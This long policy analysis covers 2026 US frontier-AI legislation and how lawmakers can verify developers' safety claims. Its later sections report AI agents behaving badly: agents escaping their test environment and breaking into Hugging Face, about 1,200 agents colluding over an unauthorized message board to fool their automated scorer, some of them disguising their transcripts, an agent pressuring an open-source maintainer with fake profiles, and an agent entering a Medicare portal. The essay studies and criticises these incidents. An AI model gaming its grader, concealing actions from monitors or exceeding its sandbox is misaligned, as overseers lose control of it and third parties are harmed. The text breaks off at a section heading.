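The FRONTIER Act grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, which ran to 269 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and in July introduced the parts that concern the Commerce Department as a separate bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement archived by Capitol Releases.

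The duties grow with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level in Anthropic's framework, must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers (revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years) must also publish a safety framework, follow it and be audited yearly. Only very large developers (revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending) must hire a licensed evaluator to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

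"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives the evaluator wide discretion, because almost any model that millions of people use has large benefits.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

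A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for the licensing of evaluators. This rulemaking power is the part of the bill best suited to a fast-moving risk. But the summary describes only an authority to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If training comes to require less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the summary describes no way for the agency to lower it.

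Section 9 would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their protections for minors and their rules for people who use or deploy AI. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that preemption would take effect at once while the market for evaluators would take years to develop, the same gap Khan found in OpenAI's blueprint. Carson also noted that the preemption would never expire, although the June draft had limited it to three years.

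A finding about a developer's own model helped make the case for the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She almost certainly meant the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Such incidents, she said, "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The escape directly supports the bill's duty to report loss of control, but it can't be the origin of that duty, since the sponsors began working on the text well before July.

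### OpenAI's September call

On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This was a smaller change from June than the headline suggests, because the blueprint had already asked for a mandatory evaluation. The evidence had changed from "early signs" of self-improvement, which are hard to check, to a break-in to Hugging Face's systems, which Hugging Face could confirm.

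The incident also supports broader rules than OpenAI had asked for in June. The agents escaped during an internal test, so an evaluation just before release could have come too late to prevent the escape. A legislator concerned mainly with the escape would want rules on how companies test and use models internally. Such rules would intrude on a developer's daily work much more than a check before release.

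Within a week, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger combination of measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws.

### Anthropic's October draft

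On October 16, Politico published the text of Anthropic's own bill and reported that the company had been pitching it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carries Reuters' account, explains how the bill would stop a dangerous model.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have until 72 hours after the end of the assessment to report it to Commerce, even if they had found it much earlier.

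Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the model.

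Suppose an evaluator found that a model from Larkfield, the invented developer, could help attackers disable a water utility and seriously injure 40 people. Commerce could not ask a court for an order on that basis, even if the attack were days away and easy to foresee. If the attack threatened 60 people, Commerce could go to court, but it would have to prove its own case.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects to these numbers and notes that the bill would leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud. The numbers are high, but Anthropic took them from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same ones. FRONTIER also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a model could help criminals carry out 40 attacks costing $50 million each, or $2 billion in total, without meeting the threshold. The draft differs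 from FRONTIER more in its list of causes than in its numbers, because FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

No incident that developers have disclosed has caused damage on this scale, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. The power might still be usable, because the test is the harm a model threatens rather than the harm it has done. But a judge would have to infer a billion-dollar danger from incidents that caused far less damage.

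The table compares the draft with Anthropic's own framework and with the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator standards | Evaluators certify their independence; government explores licensing, ratings and random assignment | Commerce licenses and oversees evaluators | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
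| Power to stop a model | An agency acts on listed violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk; lawmakers may require it to go to court | Commerce orders a suspension for imminent risk; the developer can then challenge it | Commerce must first persuade a federal judge that the risk is imminent |
| Later rulemaking | Yearly review of who is covered, and possibly other agency rules | Three sets of rules within 180 days, and power to raise the thresholds | Almost none |
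| State law | No preemption unless federal law matches the framework's strongest measures, and then only narrowly | No new state duties on risk transparency, outside evaluation or incident reporting | Similar to FRONTIER, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Liability | No immunity or safe harbor; state claims survive | Generally applicable state law survives | State common-law liability survives, according to Anthropic |

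An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. That is partly accurate, since a requirement to go to court was among the options in the June framework. But under the framework, a "significant" risk was enough for the agency to seek a remedy, and the risk had to be imminent only for provisional orders made before a court had ruled. The draft bill would let Commerce block a model only if the risk was imminent. The framework would also have let the agency stop further deployments by a company that skipped its evaluation, which the reported blocking power does not cover.

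### The criticism and Anthropic's defense

The harshest criticism came from people who usually support AI safety laws. Bullock found the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had, but he considered it weaker than FRONTIER, a bill that Congress already had. A legislator choosing between bills needs only the comparison with FRONTIER.

In posts quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock named rulemaking and the emergency power to stop a model as the main areas where the draft is weaker than FRONTIER. He later added that the draft has no government licensing for evaluators, and predicted that auditors would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic itself described this danger in June as evaluator shopping. Bullock found the draft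 better than FRONTIER in some respects, because it would employ auditors continuously and give them better access to information. Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping and would soon have proposals on requirements for evaluators.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, focused on the power to stop a model. Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to Commerce's judgment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court must weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Both critics complain that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model running, but this is probably overstated,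 because the whole case would be about that harm. The lack of deference is more serious, because judges with no technical staff would have to decide for themselves whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Cimino answered, in a reply thezvi published in full, that halting a model is a substantial power and the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Bullock thought this caution could make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch. Anthropic had a recent reason for distrust, because the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

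The disagreement is about whether it is worse to halt a safe model or to leave a dangerous one running. Suppose that halting a safe model for 45 days would cost $2 billion, and that leaving a dangerous one running during a court case would cost $100 billion. Halting first is then better if the chance of danger is above about 2 percent. These invented figures leave out the harm Anthropic stresses, which is that an official might halt a model to punish its maker. But the more seriously a legislator takes Anthropic's warnings about dangerous models, the higher their estimate of the cost of leaving one running, and the stronger the case for an order that takes effect before the dispute is resolved, as FRONTIER's 45-day provisional order does.

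A court-first system could also move fast. Cimino compared it with the law on urgent workplace dangers, and thezvi notes that a federal court can issue a temporary order under that law before hearing the other side. Allowing the same in Anthropic's bill would remove much of the objection about delay.

FRONTIER also makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This bar on other agencies has attracted more criticism than it deserves. Cimino says that Anthropic's version leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. More unusually, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of such a risk, which led Calvin to say that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

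That power is already in dispute. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to thezvi. The states may well lose, but if Congress took away the power to issue such an order, nobody would find out whether they had a good case, and only Commerce could bring the next one.

Hashim also objects that the draft is rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would have to come from Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law. This rigidity fits Anthropic's own warnings worse than anything else in the draft. Its co-founder Jack Clark has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to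 twelve months. If either is even roughly right, Congress can't know in 2026 which dangers the law will need to cover in 2028. An agency would therefore need to be able to revise the rules, and the draft provides almost no power to do so.

Anthropic did change other parts of its request to match new evidence from the summer's incidents. Cimino said that the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, and would require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The June framework required developers to report a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might have gone unreported. Thezvi argues that the thresholds would still keep that incident from triggering either provision. He is probably right about a court order, but the new reporting duty, as Cimino describes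 it, appears to cover the incident.

### Preemption after the leak

Anthropic had backed California's S.B. 53 in September 2025, explaining that federal rules would be better but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported. Its draft would now override much of that law, which is consistent with its stated principle if the federal replacement is stronger. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, replied that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law. He argued that by Anthropic's own June standard, it should contain no preemption.

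Cimino defended preemption as a normal part of the federal system, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. These comparisons better support his critics' case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors before they run, and the Food and Drug Administration approves high-risk devices before they go on sale. In both cases, Congress displaced state rules after giving a federal agency the power to set standards and refuse permission, but the October draft gives the Commerce Department neither power.

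He also gave the practical reason that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it limits the states. That may be true, and it could justify accepting preemption to get a bill passed, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous the models are.

By October 20, Anthropic had admitted that its preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Baker Botts was still describing the October text on November 5, and no revised draft appears to have been published by early December.

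Trahan moved first, proposing on November 19 to change FRONTIER's preemption to floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. These additions would bring the bill closer to what the developers say they are seeing. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

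Floor preemption fits a fast-growing risk better than a ceiling does, because states can respond to a new danger while Congress is still debating. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the main difficulty, which is deciding which law is more protective. Suppose a state gives developers 24 hours to report an incident but fines them very little, while the federal law allows 15 days and fines them heavily. A court could reasonably find either law more protective. Congress would have to specify whether judges should compare whole laws or single provisions.

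Industry groups prefer one national rule. Matt Schruers leads CCIA, a trade group whose members have included Google and Meta. At a panel on December 1, he argued that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weaker argument for FRONTIER than for broader bills, since few small businesses train models with 10²⁶ operations. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that most of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the estimate assumes.

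On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. This approach would address cases in which a company can't obey both laws, without requiring Congress to remove state laws that merely require more. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticized a three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to FRONTIER as introduced, because its preemption has no end date.

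Other developers have pressed for lighter state rules without presenting a risk finding alongside the request. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist's post quoted by thezvi, who describes the money as opposing regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic give legislators more to evaluate than a lawsuit or campaign donation does, because anyone can compare what they say about the danger with what they ask for.

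### Liability

In its clearest request on liability, Anthropic asks Congress to give it no protection. Under its June framework, obeying a federal law would not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. This fits its findings. If a company reports that its model could contribute to mass casualties, excusing it from paying for them would weaken its reason to prevent them. The position could also cost Anthropic a great deal, which makes it more believable than a request that would save it money.

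A reasonable argument for limiting liability is that a company that publishes a warning about its model creates evidence that it foresaw the harm, which a plaintiff can use in court. Fear of such lawsuits could lead developers to test or publish less. A safe harbor for companies that disclose everything would remove that fear, but it would also remove victims' claims. Anthropic's framework would take the milder step of exempting incident reports to the government from public-records laws. Plaintiffs would have more trouble finding the reports but would keep their claims.

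The October draft kept at least part of the June position. Cimino says it preserves state common law on liability, the rules developed by judges rather than legislatures. The framework had also protected claims under state statutes. Stanciuc says the draft leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, but a claim that relied on a preempted frontier-safety law might not survive.

The draft would also keep liability where it works least well. A lawsuit for damages comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $60 billion in assets caused $300 billion of damage, its victims would recover at most a fifth of their losses, and the company would have had too little reason to be careful. A court order can prevent the harm. The draft would take the power to issue such orders from the states, although for catastrophic risks that power is probably worth more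 than the right to sue later.

OpenAI's blueprint calls for liability for severe harms and rejects a blanket safe harbor. Khan considers this the hardest part of the proposal to pin down, because OpenAI states it as a single principle. Liability also matters more in OpenAI's plan than in Anthropic's, because if CAISI can't block a release, the prospect of paying damages is one of the few things that would make a developer hold back. Rejecting only a "blanket" safe harbor leaves room for narrower protections, and a legislator should ask which ones OpenAI has in mind.

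OpenAI also reportedly backed Illinois SB 3444, a bill on AI developers' liability, and Anthropic reportedly opposed it. If these reports are correct, the two companies disagreed more in Illinois than their federal proposals suggest. Legislators can check the reports against the witness slips Illinois publishes, on which organizations record whether they support or oppose a bill.

The June discussion draft in Congress would also have made evaluators immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Few firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But an evaluator that is paid by a developer and can't be sued has little to lose from a careless report except its license. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the immunity. Anthropic's October draft has no licenses, so adding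 the immunity to it would remove most of the remaining pressure on evaluators to do careful work.

The companies' October request for an antitrust exemption is also a liability request. The risk findings support part of it. If competition pushes developers to release models before they understand them, an agreement to slow down could make everyone safer, but antitrust law might punish the companies for making one. That would justify an exemption for agreements on testing and pauses, with a regulator reviewing each agreement. The broad exemption the companies sought could also protect agreements on prices or customers, and findings about dangerous models give Congress no reason to allow those.

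## Who can check what lawmakers are told

If a finding is false, it doesn't matter whether the policy request fits it. Government testers and invited investigators can check some findings, but only with the developer's permission. Victims of an incident, committees with subpoena power and employees who come forward don't need permission, but each sees only part of what happened.

### The British tests of Mythos

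*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of test that the institute ran in April 2026. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

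These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was well ahead of earlier models at attacking networks on its own. They don't confirm its better-known claim, that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, because the institute tested the model on simulated networks. Those networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say for sure whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

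Anthropic later gave the AI Security Institute a newer version of the model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much by chance about 37 percent of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which covers an industrial control system, provides better evidence. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version never did.

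Any reassurance that lawmakers took from Mythos's failure on Cooling Tower, the industrial test in Anthropic's system card, was therefore out of date by the end of May. The failure was weak grounds for reassurance from the start. The institute explained in April that Mythos got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer network, so the result didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Each result comes from a particular version of Mythos, though lawmakers hear about it as if it were one fixed model.

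By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could do so. The institute also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. In February, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. The institute says it is unclear whether progress has permanently sped up, so a developer that tells Congress it has is claiming more than the best outside evidence supports.

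The institute has also published findings unfavorable to the models' makers. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) to Anthropic, the institute disclosed on August 4 that agents running on the company's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during one of the institute's tests. One agent reportedly tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer. The institute could report this without asking Anthropic for records because it ran the test itself, but its own precautions had evidently failed too.

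### The investigation inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published several accounts of how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the first, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to a hacking test called ExploitGym and broke in to get the answers. OpenAI did not mention in that account that agents had worked together.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), reported quite different findings on August 26. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were sharing an unauthorized message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they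 could fool it, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

A developer can respond to agents stealing answers by hiding the answers better, but if hundreds of agents cooperate to deceive the system that grades them, a legislator would also want to know who monitors them and whether the monitoring can be trusted. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had disguised some of their actions. The researchers saw only small tests of this, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer rather than people. Still, the agents had learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, which are the first thing a congressional investigator would request.

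On the same day, OpenAI published a technical report that greatly changed its July account. The July post said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the technical report, an internal team had already noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet around May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken over an internal server. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and resumed cyber tests on July 7, the day before the events that led to the break-in began. Axios reported these missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

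Hugging Face, the victim, also supplied the link that identified OpenAI as the attacker. OpenAI's alert on July 19 gave no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

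One of OpenAI's statements was accurate but left out something lawmakers would have wanted to know. On July 28, the company wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, it disclosed that on July 19 a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had used material left by the earlier agents to regain control of an internal server. OpenAI stresses that this model was distinct from Astra, with different final-stage training. The company may not have established all this by July 28, but anyone reassured about Astra by the July statement would have read too much into it.

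### What the investigators could not see

The outside researchers did not confirm the warning signs or the July timeline. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI had limited their work to June 26 through July 13 and to seven questions, one of which it added. The agreement excluded the agents' behavior in training since May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers say at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, which helps readers judge how much the removals matter.

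The researchers started with two days at OpenAI's offices and about 285 transcripts selected by the company, a selection that could determine their conclusions even unintentionally. They asked for more, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. The final set of roughly 1,300 transcripts included 1,196 found by a simple search. To test whether the set was complete, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. The return visits substantially changed the report, so the public would have received a worse account if the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI first offered.

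The main weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the transcript reading. The researchers gave it this work because many transcripts ran to millions of words and word fragments. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. They could not question the other model, which drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers.

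METR wants deeper investigations to trace misbehavior to the training that caused it and assess whether the planned fixes would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How long disclosure took

The dates below cover three incidents in which models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion into its systems before it knew who was behind it. In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files behind an Australian statistics website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the government emails and text messages that provide the most detailed timeline.

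| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 8 to 13, 2026, with the main intrusion from July 11 | July 20 | By July 16, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's own notice unknown | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | Earliest in April 2026; other dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 by Anthropic |
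| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 by the Australian prime minister |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to July 18. That is probably a mistake, because the 84-day delay Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of fits only June 18.

OpenAI took 55 of those 84 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. It hadn't looked for the breach until it reviewed billions of old runs after the Hugging Face attack, so it wasn't concealing anything for most of the delay. The same may be true of Anthropic, whose earliest breach went undisclosed for at least three months. Anthropic blamed its breaches on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, that left the test environment connected to the internet. That helps explain the breaches, but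 lawmakers can't learn from it when Anthropic found out about them.

The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". Showing that an agent did not read patient records can reasonably take weeks. But the website, which had a flaw that others could have exploited, stayed online until September 15. When OpenAI found a flaw in the software on its own server in July, it told the software's maker the next day. That case was simpler because OpenAI could inspect the server directly, but it shows that the company could send a warning before finishing an investigation.

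OpenAI has since accepted much of this criticism. It apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon also supported mandatory reporting of breaches and said OpenAI was reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

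The dates give some support to the suspicion that OpenAI disclosed selectively. OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face attack one day after linking it to its own agents, but the victim had already announced the attack. It took four weeks to report the Australian Medicare breach, which nobody else had noticed. It emailed Australia about it at 2:42 a.m. local time on September 10, which was still September 9 in the United States, the day OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI could cite the Hugging Face attack in its public case for those rules, but American lawmakers had no public account of the breach of an allied government's website for another two weeks.

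On September 16, OpenAI published six reports under a new framework for disclosing such incidents, but none covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying a report is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, but OpenAI also promises an initial notice on that track as soon as possible. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the Guardian reported that Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it yet.

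An innocent explanation fits almost as well. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious and occupied the whole company, while the Medicare breach was one entry in an enormous review. Three incidents are too few to show which explanation is right, and the sample leaves out any incident that a company found and never disclosed. As in the theory of withheld findings, lawmakers can learn little from a company's silence unless they know that it has looked for incidents.

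Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, checked once a day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. On September 18, the agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. A legislature that can't get a company's logs can still ask its own government for the company's emails. These details are public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and the government tabled almost 100 pages in November.

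### What Congress can demand

Members of Congress have mostly written letters. On July 31, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, they raised the concern that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic to release the logs of its three breaches and answer 17 sets of questions by August 24. Several of the questions are good ones for any developer. They asked when Anthropic first learned of each breach, how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. The last two answers would show Congress what share of these events Anthropic had disclosed, which a briefing on one incident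 can't show.

Casar's group also challenged Anthropic's interpretation. Anthropic had classified the breaches as operational failures rather than alignment failures, meaning the models mistakenly believed the internet was simulated and did not have bad aims. The evidence appeared to be the models' written reasoning. In its letter, the group cited Anthropic's own research finding that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behavior, and asked whether the company had tested the explanation in any other way. Someone needs to ask this kind of question in a closed briefing, but an aide without technical help is unlikely to do so.

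Neither letter could compel an answer. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but it also depends on cooperation unless a committee issues a subpoena. As the midterm results came in, Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow.

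A committee that obtained the logs would need help similar to what the outside researchers had when they analyzed theirs. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services and could question nine of the company's researchers. Any model that helps Congress analyze the logs should preferably be one that did not take part in the attack.

Lying to Congress is a crime only in some circumstances. Perjury requires an oath. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code does not, and it punishes knowingly and willfully false statements about material facts with up to five years in prison. For Congress, it applies only to certain administrative matters, to documents that the law requires someone to submit, and to investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or other congressional body. It would cover a lie to a committee investigating the Hugging Face attack, but probably not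 a lobbyist's lie in an ordinary meeting with a member's aide. Whether it covers a lie in a briefing for committee staff could depend on whether the committee had opened a review.

The law is even weaker against selective disclosure. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, shows an aide only the one alarming result from twenty tests. It has said nothing false, and concealing a fact is generally a crime under section 1001 only if the speaker had a legal duty to reveal it. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a misleading answer under oath is not perjury if it is literally true, because the questioner is responsible for following up. An aide should get the number of tests in writing, and a committee that wants the answer to carry legal force should ask for it as part of a formal review.

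### What developers must report

California's S.B. 53 partly fills this gap. It prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban also covers statements outside hearings and investigations, so it could apply to a closed briefing in Washington, though a company might argue that the First Amendment protects what it tells lawmakers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers, and would first have to find out what the company said at the briefing.

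The same law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

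All three states define a critical safety incident identically, and the definition may not include the attack on Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

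Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation found that some agents had disguised what they did, which strengthens the case that the deception condition was met. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than its staff. The last condition remains the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably be even further from qualifying.

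Even if the laws had covered the Medicare breach, they would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, it would have had to report it to state agencies in New York by August 15 and in California by August 27, both well before Australia was told. Arnold and Llerena add that the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and that some restrict what a state may share about a company's internal use of its models. They propose requiring companies to report surprising or security-related incidents before anyone is hurt, and giving agencies the power to ask for details.

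Employees can reveal tests that a company ran but left off its slides, which none of these reports would do. S.B. 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

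The protection has gaps that matter for congressional briefings. An engineer outside the safety team may not qualify. A safety researcher who reports that a lobbyist exaggerated a modest risk may not qualify either, because exaggeration is not itself a danger to the public, though it might violate the ban on misleading statements. It is also unclear whether a congressional aide counts as a federal authority. A researcher who wants to correct a briefing would be safer going to the attorney general than to the congressional office that was briefed.

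### Evaluators whom the developer admits

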